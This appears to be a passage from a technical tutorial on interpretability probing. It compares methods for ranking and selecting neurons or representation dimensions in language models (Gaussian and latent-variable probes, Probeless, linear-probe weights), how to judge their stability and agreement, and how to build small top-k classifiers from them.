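The method is computationally feasible because any subset of a Gaussian's coordinates is also Gaussian, and its parameters are already known. For dimensions 12 and 300, they are entries 12 and 300 of each mean vector and the two-by-two block of each covariance matrix where rows and columns 12 and 300 meet, so nothing has to be refitted. Greedy selection still compares 37,175 candidate sets, but each comparison only requires evaluating a small formula on the held-out words.

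Because each label has its own covariance matrix, the probe can also use differences that a linear probe misses. Suppose a dimension averages zero for both singular and plural nouns, with a standard deviation of 1 for singulars and 5 for plurals. A single threshold is not much use here because the means are the same. But a value close to zero is more likely to come from a singular noun, and an extreme value of either sign is more likely to come from a plural. If the two labels were equally common, a Gaussian probe would be right about 82 percent of the time.

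Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to the final layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages. Their labels came from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, collections of sentences with grammatical annotations. They fitted the Gaussians on the training set, selected 50 dimensions on the validation set and measured the results on the test set.

The log-likelihood, log p(y | h), can be used to compute a lower bound on the mutual information, which is how many bits of information the dimensions contain about the label. The bound is the uncertainty of the label minus the average negative log-likelihood, both in bits. If two labels are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for every word has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.32 bits, so the dimensions contain at least 0.68 bits of information about the label.

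Unlike accuracy, this measure is not inflated when one label is very common. For Latin, the probe's average accuracy was slightly above the 65 percent achieved by always guessing the most common label, and the estimated information was close to zero.

But log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the probe in the example above gives the correct label a probability of only 0.001 for one word in ten, it is still right 90 percent of the time, but the estimate drops to −0.29 bits. A negative estimate means the probe would get a higher log-likelihood by ignoring the activations and reporting how common each label is. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues kept selecting dimensions even when the log-likelihood fell, because a noisy dimension can lower it while raising accuracy.

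The method's main weakness is that it makes confident mistakes when activations are not Gaussian (bell-shaped). Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two dimensions of fastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word, that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but clearly not Gaussian. Their probe did not rank this pair highly, and they found it only by fitting a distribution that allows for more extreme values.

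The problem grows as more dimensions are added. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, tested the Gaussian probe on random sets of dimensions from multilingual BERT, for 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute. They divided the estimated information by the label's uncertainty, so 1 means complete information about the label. The average was −0.15 for sets of 10 dimensions, −1.20 for sets of 50 and about −1,067 for all 768. Adding a dimension cannot reduce the true information, so these figures reflect the poor fit of the Gaussians. The probe was still often more accurate than its competitors.

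A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions contains 295,296 distinct numbers, far too many to estimate from a few hundred words. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore combined the measured covariances with a prior that treats the dimensions as uncorrelated, and left out any grammatical value with fewer than 100 distinct words in any of the three portions of the data. This excluded rare forms such as the Spanish future tense.

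### One probe for every subset

The latent-variable probe of Stańczak and colleagues can also score any set of dimensions after a single round of training, but it does not assume that activations are Gaussian. It is usually a linear classifier with every dimension outside the chosen set zeroed. An ordinary linear probe is badly suited to scoring subsets because its weights are fitted to the full vector. On random sets of 50 dimensions, it averaged an information score of −0.18.

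The solution is to make missing dimensions a normal part of training. Stańczak and colleagues treat the set C as an unobserved (latent) random variable and define the probability of a label as an average over all sets:

p(y | h) = Σ p(y | C, h) p(C)

The sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so they introduce a second distribution, q(C), from which it is easy to draw sets, and maximize a quantity that never exceeds the true log-likelihood:

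log p(y | h) ≥ E_q[log p(y, C | h)] + H(q)

E_q is the average over sets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher when q spreads its probability over many sets. Including H(q) discourages q from concentrating on a few sets during training.

At each training step, the procedure draws five sets from q, zeroes the dimensions outside each set and computes the probability of the correct label. It adjusts the probe's weights to raise that probability, and adjusts q to make sets that gave good predictions more likely. After training, greedy selection runs on the validation data as in the Gaussian method, with the same weights for every candidate set.

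Stańczak and colleagues tried two forms of q. In Poisson sampling, each dimension d has a positive number w_d and enters the set independently with probability

w_d / (1 + w_d)

so a dimension with w_d = 3 enters three times out of four. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the set, with every size equally likely, and then draws a set of that size. The extra step matters for small sets. If every w_d is 1, Poisson sampling yields 384 dimensions on average and almost never fewer than 340. A probe trained on such sets gets hardly any practice with sets of ten. This is probably why conditional Poisson sampling did better on random sets of 10 dimensions, with an average information score of 0.04 compared with −0.18. With 250 or more dimensions, the two were nearly equal.

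For number in English, training with Poisson sampling took seconds or minutes on one graphics card, as did training the Gaussian probe or a single linear probe. Retraining for every candidate set took several hours. Conditional Poisson sampling requires more computation, because the time needed to compute its entropy grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Stańczak and colleagues recommend plain Poisson sampling for large experiments.

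The probe loses precision because one set of weights has to serve every combination of dimensions. Stańczak and colleagues compared the conditional Poisson probe on six attributes with probes retrained for each set of dimensions. On random sets of 50 dimensions, the retrained probes had an average information score of 0.36, and the conditional Poisson probe had only 0.21. With 100 dimensions the scores were 0.52 and 0.35, and with 500 they were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.77. Sharing weights therefore lowers the score most for small sets, which matter most for a neuron readout.

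### Differences between label means

Probeless, the method that Antverg and Belinkov proposed, involves no probe at all. For each label y, average the vectors of all words with that label to get a mean vector μ_y. The score of dimension d is the sum of the absolute differences between the means for every pair of labels:

r_d = Σ |μ_y,d − μ_y′,d|

Sorting the dimensions by r_d gives the ranking. With two labels, the score is the difference between the two means. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) uses a version for a single concept, which compares the mean for words with the concept to the mean for all other words.

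The method calculates averages in one pass over the data, then sorts the dimensions. It has no penalties to choose and no training that can fail, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. This made it easy for Antverg and Belinkov to apply it to 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

When there are exactly three labels, the middle mean has no effect on the formula's result. If a dimension's means for masculine, feminine and neuter words are 0, 0.5 and 1, the three differences are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2. If the means are 0, 0 and 1, the differences are 0, 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. A dimension that could distinguish all three genders therefore scores no higher than one that only distinguishes neuter from the rest. The formula also gives each pair of labels equal weight, even if one label is rare and its mean is computed from few words.

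### A large difference that separates poorly

Probeless ignores how much activations vary around the label means. Suppose singular and plural nouns are equally common, and two dimensions, A and B, have bell-shaped activations for each label. On A, the label means differ by 2.0 and the standard deviation within each label is 4. On B, the means differ by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Probeless ranks A first because its means differ more.

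Now put a threshold halfway between the means of each dimension. On A, each mean is 1.0 from the threshold, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. The two bell curves overlap almost completely, and the threshold classifies about 60 percent of the nouns correctly. On B, each mean is 0.25 from the threshold, or 2.5 standard deviations, and the threshold classifies about 99 percent correctly. In general, if Δ is the difference between the means and σ the standard deviation, the accuracy is

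Φ(Δ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Only the ratio of Δ to σ matters.

| Measure | Dimension A | Dimension B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between means (Probeless) | 2.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.5 | 5 | B |
| Weight in a linear probe without penalties | 0.125 | 50 | B |
| Accuracy with a midpoint threshold | 60% | 99% | B |

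The linear probe ranks A and B in the right order but exaggerates the difference. If the dimensions are uncorrelated within each label, the ideal weight is Δ/σ², which makes B's weight 400 times as large as A's. Part of this difference comes from the units. Multiplying every activation of B by 10 would not change its accuracy, but it would divide its weight by 10 and multiply its Probeless score by 10, which would put B ahead of A in the Probeless ranking too. Units do not affect the Gaussian method, because a change of scale multiplies the density for every label by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. The Gaussian method would select B first, as would Predictivity, which depends only on whether an activation is above or below its average.

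Penalties on the weights can reverse the linear probe's ranking of A and B. When all weights are zero, a small increase in a dimension's weight reduces the average prediction error at a rate of Δ/4. If λ₁ is larger than this rate, the weight stays at zero. The limit is 0.5 for A and 0.125 for B, so with λ₁ between these values, A gets a nonzero weight and B does not. A heavily penalized probe thus ranks A above B, as Probeless does, because B would need a large weight to be useful and the penalty grows with the weight. The penalties that Durrani and colleagues chose for BERT, with a λ₁ of at most 0.001, were far too small to reverse the ranking, so B would rank well above A.

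Scale also affects how reliable a Probeless ranking is. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 4 and no connection to the label, then with 100 words per label its means will differ by more than 0.5 over a third of the time by chance, and it will then rank above B. Among hundreds of dimensions, a few with large variance could easily reach the top of the list this way.

The simplest remedy is to divide each difference by the standard deviation within the labels, which gives Cohen's d. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion-sensitive neurons in a model that processes images and text, uses Cohen's d as one of several ways to select neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* lists the F-statistic, which compares the variance between the labels with the variance within them. For 1,000 nouns, half plural, the F-statistic would be about 63 for A and 6,250 for B.

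Keeping the original scale can be useful, however, because the next layer of the encoder receives the raw values. If that layer's weights on A and B are similar, the label affects it more through A. A ranking by Cohen's d is a better guide to how well each dimension predicts the label, but not necessarily to how strongly each one affects the model.

### How correlated dimensions distort the weights

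Even with standardized activations, each weight depends on all the other dimensions in the probe. The simplest case is duplication. Suppose an informative dimension would have a weight of 1 on its own, but the probe's input contains four nearly identical copies of it. A small λ₂ penalty divides the weight evenly, so each copy gets 0.25, and a less informative dimension with a weight of 0.4 ranks above all four. A λ₁ penalty is the same however the weight is divided among exact copies, so small random differences between near-copies determine which one ranks first and which ones drop to zero.

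Duplication is likely when a probe covers all layers of BERT at once, as in the work of Durrani and colleagues, because residual connections keep the same coordinate similar in neighbouring layers. Combining both penalties makes the choice between copies less arbitrary, but the probe can still divide weight between them.

One partial remedy is adaptive thresholding (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*), which repeatedly removes the units with the smallest weights and retrains the probe on the rest. In the example, removing two of the copies would raise the weights of the other two to 0.5, above the weaker dimension's 0.4.

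Copies affect the other rankings differently. Probeless scores each dimension separately and would rank all four copies together near the top, so the top ten dimensions might hold little more information than the top three. Greedy selection with the Gaussian or latent-variable probe would choose one copy early and the others late, because they add almost nothing to the first. The greedy ranking works well for building a small classifier, but a low-ranked dimension may still be informative.

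Correlation between dimensions can also give a large weight to a dimension that has no connection with the label, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a simple case with two inputs, one containing the signal plus a disturbance and the other only the disturbance. Subtracting the right multiple of the second input from the first leaves the signal. In BERT, for example, one dimension might reflect both whether a noun is plural and its position in the sentence, while another reflects only position. A linear probe can use the second dimension to remove the effect of position from the first.

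*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a formula for a noisy version of this case. The label Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = Z + H₁, x₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are Gaussian noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives the two inputs weights in the proportion

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

If s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.3 and c = 0.9, the weight of x₂ is three times that of x₁, with the opposite sign. A ranking by absolute weight would put x₂ first, yet x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. The accuracy is 84 percent with x₁ alone and 99 percent with both.

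The large weight on x₂ is misleading if the ranking is meant to show where the encoder stores grammatical number, but not if it is meant to find the best pair of inputs for a classifier, since that pair includes x₂. Greedy selection with the Gaussian method serves both purposes here, because it picks x₁ first and then x₂. Probeless would give x₂ a score of zero and miss its contribution. Greedy selection can also fail when two dimensions are useful only in combination, because adding either one alone would not improve the prediction.

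The methods rank the dimensions of real encoders quite differently, but with some overlap. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 dimensions under linear weights, the Gaussian method and Probeless. Two random selections of 100 would share 13 dimensions on average, and three would share 1.7. The three rankings shared more than 1.7 dimensions for every language, attribute and layer tested. Linear weights and Probeless usually overlapped the most. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to both methods selecting dimensions that separate the labels, whereas the Gaussian method selects only by performance.

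Much larger disagreements also occur. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used two methods to select neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of various language models. The first used the weights of a probe with a λ₁ penalty. The second tested each neuron separately and kept it if the probability of its activation being higher on a random human text than on a random model-generated text was above 0.7 or below 0.3. For text from four of the models, including GPT-4, the weights selected between 58 and 74 neurons and the separate tests between 238 and 784, and the two selections were largely different. Differences in activation scale cannot explain all of this, because the separate tests depend only on the order of the activations. A more likely reason is that many neurons carry overlapping information, so the separate tests keep all of them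 while the penalized probe keeps a few and adds others that are useful only in combination.

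## Judging a ranking and choosing between rankings

The usual way to test a ranking is to keep its top k dimensions, train a probe on them and measure the probe's accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, and Durrani and colleagues all did this, each using the kind of probe that had produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy mixes how well the ranking orders the dimensions with how well the probe classifies.

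A worse ranking can score higher if it is tested with a stronger probe. In an invented example, a Gaussian probe reaches 90 percent with the top ten dimensions of its own ranking, and a linear probe reaches 85 percent with the top ten of its own. When the probes swap rankings, the Gaussian probe rises to 92 percent and the linear probe falls to 80 percent. Both probes do better with the linear ranking, so the Gaussian method was ahead only because its probe is stronger.

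### Every ranking with both probes

Antverg and Belinkov ran this kind of swap on multilingual BERT, using nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as number and tense, and layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every attribute was available in every language, which left 156 combinations. For each combination, they computed three rankings (linear weights, Gaussian and Probeless), reversed each one, and added a random order. They trained a linear and a Gaussian probe on the top k dimensions of all seven orders, for k up to 150. A reversed ranking starts with the lowest-scoring dimensions, so its first 150 have none in common with the first 150 of the original.

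In almost half of the combinations, every original ranking gave higher accuracy than the random order and every reversed ranking gave lower accuracy than the random order, as one would hope. This was true whichever probe was used.

The other combinations followed two stranger patterns. In one, beyond a certain number of dimensions, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own. In the other, the Gaussian probe soon stopped improving or got worse, sometimes falling below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The linear probe with a random or reversed ranking then beat the Gaussian probe with its own. In these cases, anyone who compared only the accuracies would conclude that the worst dimensions are better than the best ones.

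Antverg and Belinkov found the three patterns with a clustering algorithm they had set to find three groups, so the borders between the patterns depend partly on that choice. But most combinations followed the same pattern in XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

The rankings look much more reasonable when the probe stays the same. Compared with the random order, each probe was significantly more accurate with any original ranking and significantly less accurate with any reversed one. All three methods therefore tend to put informative dimensions near the top.

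### Memorized words

One reason for a probe's high accuracy may be that it has memorized words. "The" is a determiner wherever it appears, so a probe that can recognize the word from its vector can label it correctly without any information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task. It gives every word type (every distinct word) a random label and keeps that label for all its occurrences, so "walked" might always be a 2 and "table" always a 1. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. Control-task selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

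selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Even a linear probe can memorize a lot. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained one on RoBERTa's activations for chunking, which means predicting whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase or forms one by itself. Accuracy was 95.9 percent and selectivity 16.9 points, so the probe also got 79.0 percent of the random labels right. On another task, finding the smallest phrase that contains two given words, accuracy was only 84.4 percent but selectivity was 59.9 points. The random labels in that task were assigned to pairs of words, and there are many more pairs than single words to memorize. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes on one task but not for comparing tasks.

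In the experiments of Antverg and Belinkov, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one in every combination and with every ranking, above a certain number of dimensions. This is plausible because the linear probe is smaller. For each label, a Gaussian probe on k dimensions has k means and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances, while a linear probe has k weights and a constant. With 10 dimensions, the Gaussian probe has 65 parameters per label and the linear probe has 11. With 150 dimensions, they have 11,475 and 151.

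Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian probe memorizes, but low selectivity shows only that a probe can memorize, not that it does so on the real labels. Their better evidence is that most of the part-of-speech combinations fall into the pattern where the Gaussian probe is far ahead. Some parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, consist of a small fixed set of words, which makes memorization especially useful. However, they had already dropped all labels with fewer than 100 distinct words, which removed most such words from the data, so this may not be the whole explanation.

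Memorization also does not explain the results for small sets of dimensions very well. The Gaussian probe had the least room to memorize at 10 dimensions, yet it beat the linear probe with six of the seven rankings there, compared with five at both 50 and 150. With few dimensions, its advantage probably comes partly from differences between labels in variance and correlation, which a linear probe cannot use.

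### The best ranking at each size

Antverg and Belinkov tested the differences between probes and rankings for statistical significance across all 156 combinations. The table lists the three original rankings from most to least accurate, and each ranking in a list is significantly more accurate than the next at the 5 percent level.

| Dimensions kept | With the linear probe | With the Gaussian probe |
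|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian, Probeless, linear weights | Gaussian, Probeless, linear weights |
| 50 | linear weights, Gaussian, Probeless | Gaussian, linear weights, Probeless |
| 150 | linear weights, Probeless, Gaussian | Gaussian, linear weights, Probeless |

With ten dimensions, the results for the two probes agree completely. Both perform best with the Gaussian ranking, even though the linear probe could have used its own. This is good evidence that the ranking itself is good, since nothing in the linear probe's design favours it.

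Antverg and Belinkov also conclude that linear weights give the better ranking for large sets, but this is true only for the linear probe. The Gaussian probe did best with the Gaussian ranking at every size. For large sets, each probe was most accurate with its own ranking, so neither gives a neutral comparison of the rankings. For someone who wants a classifier, the relevant result is that at 150 dimensions the linear probe with linear weights was more accurate than any other pairing of the two probes with the three rankings.

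The Gaussian ranking may lose its advantage because greedy selection tries only a tiny share of the possible larger sets of dimensions and tends to miss informative dimensions whose values don't follow a bell curve.

Probeless usually comes last with 50 or more dimensions, but it did best when Antverg and Belinkov altered the selected dimensions to see whether the model's output changed.

### Agreement between methods

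Accuracy becomes less informative as we select more neurons, even if we use the same probe for every ranking. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear classifier without regularization penalties on selected dimensions of BERT to distinguish words with a given part-of-speech tag from an equal number of other words. With 30 dimensions, the classifier reached 91 to 95 percent accuracy using four ranking methods and 81 percent using a random selection. With 100 dimensions, it reached 95 to 98 percent using the ranking methods and 92 percent using a random selection, which left little room for a good ranking to score higher.

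They proposed comparing the methods with each other instead, assuming that dimensions selected by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three rank dimensions by the weights of a linear probe, with a λ₁ penalty, a λ₂ penalty or both. The others are the Gaussian method, Probeless and IoU (intersection over union). In IoU, a dimension is active on a word if its activation is above a chosen percentile. The score is the number of words that have the tag and activate the dimension, divided by the number that have the tag, activate the dimension or both.

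Fan and colleagues calculated two compatibility scores from the lists of top dimensions. Both use the overlap of two lists A and B, which is the number of dimensions on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

o(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with the other methods. NeuronVote also takes into account the order in which those methods rank the dimensions. Each of the other methods gives the most points to its top-ranked dimension and fewer to each one after it. The dimensions with the most total points form a consensus list, and the method's NeuronVote score is its overlap with that list.

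Suppose one method lists dimensions 12, 40 and 7, another lists 12, 7 and 99, and we want to score a third that lists 12, 40 and 300. Its overlaps with the first two are 2/4 and 1/5, so its AvgOverlap is 0.35. For NeuronVote, the first two methods give three points to their first dimension, two to their second and one to their third. Dimension 12 gets six points, 7 gets three, 40 gets two and 99 gets one, so the consensus list is 12, 7, 40. The third method's overlap with that list is 2/4, so its NeuronVote is 0.5.

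These are the average scores for part-of-speech tags in layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT, with lists of 10, 30 and 50 dimensions:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear probe, both penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Linear probe, λ₁ only | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Linear probe, λ₂ only | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random order | 0.021 | 0.021 |

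Probeless has the highest scores here and in most other layers and models. An exception is layer 1 of BERT, where the linear probe with both penalties has a NeuronVote of 0.501 and Probeless has 0.497. In the last layer, the linear probe has 0.391 and Probeless has 0.515. Fan and colleagues think that dimensions are more strongly correlated in the last layer, which makes the weights of a linear probe less reliable.

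They also report that the methods share more than 60 percent of their top dimensions, but only the pairs that overlap most do. The linear probe with both penalties shared up to 66 percent with Probeless and up to 64 percent with the probe with only a λ₁ penalty. The probe with only a λ₂ penalty never shared more than 29 percent with another method.

### Whether agreement shows correctness

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they are likely to make different mistakes. Three of the six methods are the same linear probe with different penalties, so they are likely to share mistakes. Probeless is not fully independent of them either, because a strong λ₁ penalty, like Probeless, favours large raw differences between the label means. Fan and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.01, at least ten times the values that Durrani and colleagues chose for BERT, so part of the 66 percent overlap may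 reflect a shared preference for dimensions with a large scale.

Fan and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which methods vote by comparing Probeless with the doubly penalized linear probe under all 15 combinations of the other four methods. Probeless scored higher in 12 of them. It led by 0.233 to 0.177 when only IoU and the Gaussian method voted, so its lead does not come only from the votes of linear probes. The linear probe with only a λ₁ penalty voted in all three exceptions.

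Agreement between ranking methods does not show that a ranking is correct, even when the methods are varied. The Gaussian method is the clearest counterexample. It has the lowest agreement score of the six methods, barely above random in some layers of XLM-R, yet Antverg and Belinkov found its ranking the best with both probes for sets of ten dimensions. The two studies use different labels and models, but both results can be right. The Gaussian method selects dimensions greedily, so it avoids the near-copies that Probeless ranks together, which helps a small classifier but lowers the agreement score.

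A method can also score well because it resembles one already in the pool. To demonstrate this, Fan and colleagues devised MeanSelect, which divides the difference between the means by the range of the dimension's activations and is nearly a rescaled Probeless. MeanSelect reached a NeuronVote of 0.40 to 0.48 in BERT, and it overlapped most with Probeless.

Fan and colleagues defend voting by arguing that no ground-truth list of dimensions exists for a concept, and that drawing one up is impractical because a dimension can respond to several concepts and different sets of dimensions can capture the same one. They acknowledge that a group of similar methods could dominate the vote and that a method with entirely different selections would score badly. They consider the second case more theoretical than practical, but the Gaussian method already comes close to it. If different sets can capture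 the same concept, two methods could also select entirely different dimensions and both be right.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a study of generative language models, ranked single dimensions inside attention heads by the effect of removing them and by how much information they give about the label. The top dimension differed between the two rankings in three of five models. Yet in all three, the dimension whose removal had the largest effect predicted the label about as well by itself as the whole head did, with an AUC of at least 0.969. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) This is probably because several dimensions carry overlapping versions of one signal.

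The choice of what to measure can change the list as much as the choice of method. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) selected feed-forward neurons that detect false medical answers, once from raw activations and once from a measure of how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. The two top-50 lists had an overlap of 0.01 to 0.04, and the top-500 lists had an overlap below 0.08. Randomly chosen neurons reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, so many different lists would have worked to some extent.

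Intervening on neurons can test a ranking without a probe or a vote. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight methods of scoring neurons. It applied the same three interventions to the neuron groups each method produced, with shuffled groups as a baseline. The results favoured scores that combine the size of a neuron's activation with the sensitivity of the model's prediction to that activation. This test suits a search for neurons that the model uses, but a neuron readout only needs neurons that predict the label.

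### Whether a ranking survives new data

If a ranking identifies the dimensions that carry a skill, it should not change much when we compute it from other examples. Arps and colleagues tested this for chunking with the Penn Treebank, a collection of English newspaper sentences with marked phrases. They made two altered copies, replacing a third of the words in one and two-thirds in the other with words that occur in the same grammatical context. One altered sentence began "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". They ranked the dimensions on each version by the weights of a linear probe. This analysis appears to cover only RoBERTa, as most of theirs do.

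The table shows the percentage of top dimensions that two versions share. Two lists that each contain 1 percent of all dimensions would share 1 percent of their entries by chance, and the same rule applies to other list sizes.

| Share of dimensions kept (and overlap by chance) | Original and one-third replaced | Original and two-thirds replaced | Both altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
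| 10% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 26.6% |
| 30% | 42.6% | 38.1% | 43.7% |
| 50% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 59.4% |

The top 1 percent of dimensions, about 100, overlaps by 15 to 21 percent between versions. That is far more than chance, but about four in five of the top dimensions still differ. Longer lists overlap more, but mostly by chance. The chance-corrected overlap is (o − p)/(1 − p), where o is the observed overlap and p is the overlap expected by chance. It is between 10 and 22 percent at every cut-off that Arps and colleagues report, so longer lists are no more stable than short ones.

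Arps and colleagues suggest that the probe relies on meaning in the original sentences and more on syntax in the nonsensical ones. If so, the rankings from the two altered copies should agree best with each other. They do at most cut-offs, but by small margins, and at 1 percent they agree least. Arps and colleagues also did not repeat the ranking on fresh samples of the same kind of text, which would show how much the lists change without any change in meaning. Redundancy could explain much of the instability, since 20 to 30 percent of the dimensions were enough for full accuracy, and it made little difference whether they came from the top of the ranking, the bottom or a random selection.

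In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of resampling alone, though in a generative model, Gemma 3 4B. They trained a probe with a λ₁ penalty on 348,160 feed-forward neurons to detect false answers, and it selected 4 to 10 neurons on each of three datasets. They then refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples (random draws from the training data with replacement). The resulting lists had an average overlap o of 0.45 to 0.69, so two lists of equal length would share roughly 60 to 80 percent of their neurons.

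Changing the penalty had a larger effect. Only 3 of the 22 selected neurons were also at the top of the ranking from a probe with a λ₂ penalty, probably because 19 of the 22 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. The selected neurons still gave accurate detection, with an AUC of 0.974 on a set of biomedical questions.

More data makes a ranking more stable. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1 percent of feed-forward neurons in the generative model Qwen3-4B. The selection from 100 programming problems had an overlap o of 0.82 with the selection from all 378, and the overlap exceeded 0.89 with 200 or more problems. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller sets of problems were part of the full set.

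Stability also depends on how a method treats redundant dimensions. With Probeless, Antverg and Belinkov found that 70 of the top 100 dimensions for number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian rankings shared almost no dimensions across languages. Antverg and Belinkov consider this a possible weakness, but it could also result from redundancy, because a greedy method that picks one of several near-copies can easily pick a different one in each language.

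### A rule for choosing

The greedy Gaussian ranking is a good starting point for a readout of about ten representation dimensions. For a logistic regression on 50 or more, the weights of a linear probe are a better choice. Probeless is suitable when there are many tasks, or when the aim is to find dimensions that the model uses. These recommendations are based on results for word-level grammatical labels, and neither Antverg and Belinkov nor Fan and colleagues tested predictivity. For sentence labels and feed-forward neurons, predictivity is a reasonable first choice because it takes little compute, but no comparison shows that it is the best.

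The next step is to test the ranking by training the final classifier on the top k units and, several times, on k random units, then comparing the accuracies on new examples. If the random units do almost as well, the ranking contributes little. Word-level labels also call for a control task.

The last check is to repeat the ranking on five or more bootstrap samples. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same kind of resampling to check whether a neuron keeps its description. If the list of neurons changes between samples but the accuracy does not, the classifier is still usable, but there is no basis for claiming the skill is located in those particular neurons.

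## Building a classifier from the top neurons and deciding how many to keep

To turn a ranking of neurons into a readout, we choose how many of the top neurons to keep and fit a small classifier to their activations. The usual rule is to keep the fewest neurons that do almost as well as a probe on all the neurons.

### The top-k procedure

These steps follow the ones Durrani and colleagues used for the representation dimensions of BERT, and they work just as well for feed-forward neurons:

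1. Split the labelled examples into a training, a development and a test set.
2. Train a probe on all units and measure its development accuracy, A_all.
3. Rank the units.
4. Fit a new classifier to the top k units on the training set. For one unit this can be a threshold, for several a logistic regression.
5. Measure its development accuracy, A_k, and raise k until A_k ≥ A_all − δ, where δ is a margin chosen in advance.
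6. Measure the accuracy of the final classifier on the test set, once.

Durrani and colleagues raised k, the number of units kept, by 1 percent of the units at a time, which is about 100 in BERT. They set δ, the allowed drop in accuracy, to 0.5 percentage points. Suppose the full probe reaches 96.0 percent accuracy, and the top 200, 300 and 400 units reach 94.8, 95.3 and 95.6 percent. The search stops at 400 units, where accuracy first exceeds 95.5 percent, but the smallest number that would pass could be anywhere from 301 to 400.

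The test set has to stay out of every earlier step because the search favours classifiers that happen to do well on the development examples. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also kept their three sets separate. Predictivity scores the neurons on the development set, so that set cannot also be used to measure the final accuracy.

*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) gives pseudocode for the procedure, but two parts need changing before use. The pseudocode passes the same data to every step, and its loop stops after the first round because k is already smaller than the number of ranked units.

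### Masking and retraining

Masking is a quicker way to test the top k units than the retraining in step 4, which fits new weights to those units. Masking keeps the probe trained on all units and sets the activations of units outside the top k to zero at test time.

Masking units in a trained probe can give very different results from refitting the probe on the units that are kept. Suppose a probe has two units, and both have an activation of 3 on nouns and 1 on verbs. With a weight of 1 for each unit and a constant of −4, the total is 2 for nouns and −2 for verbs, so the sign identifies the label correctly. Masking the second unit changes the totals to −1 and −3, and the probe labels every word a verb. The first unit alone can still separate the labels perfectly with a threshold of 2. Masking failed because the weights and constant were set for both units together.

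In 2020, Durrani and colleagues tried both methods on four word-level tasks: part-of-speech tagging, chunking, CCG supertagging and semantic tagging, which labels words by categories of meaning such as location or event. The table shows BERT's test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs. For masking, they kept 20 percent of the 9,984 dimensions, or about 2,000.

| Task (number of labels) | All units | Top 20%, rest masked | Random 20%, rest masked | Bottom 20%, rest masked | Top units, retrained |
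|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (44) | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 | 95.9 with 400 units |
| Semantic tagging (73) | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 92.1 with 400 units |
| Chunking (22) | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 | 95.0 with 1,000 units |
| CCG supertagging (1,272) | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 | 92.4 with 1,500 units |

In every row, retraining gives higher accuracy with fewer units than keeping the old weights. On CCG supertagging, the top 2,000 units reach 75.1 percent accuracy with their old weights, while the top 1,500 reach 92.4 percent with new ones. Masking therefore loses accuracy mostly because the old weights no longer fit the remaining units, which still contain the information. For part-of-speech tagging, the smaller probe was also less able to memorize words. Its control-task selectivity was 31.7 points, compared with 14.5 for the probe using all units.

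Masking tests whether the ranking reflects what the trained probe relies on, and the top units beat random ones on all four tasks. The gap is 62 points for part-of-speech tagging but only 4 for CCG supertagging, partly because the probes distribute their weights differently, so its size is hard to interpret. Accuracy after retraining is the relevant measure for building a classifier.

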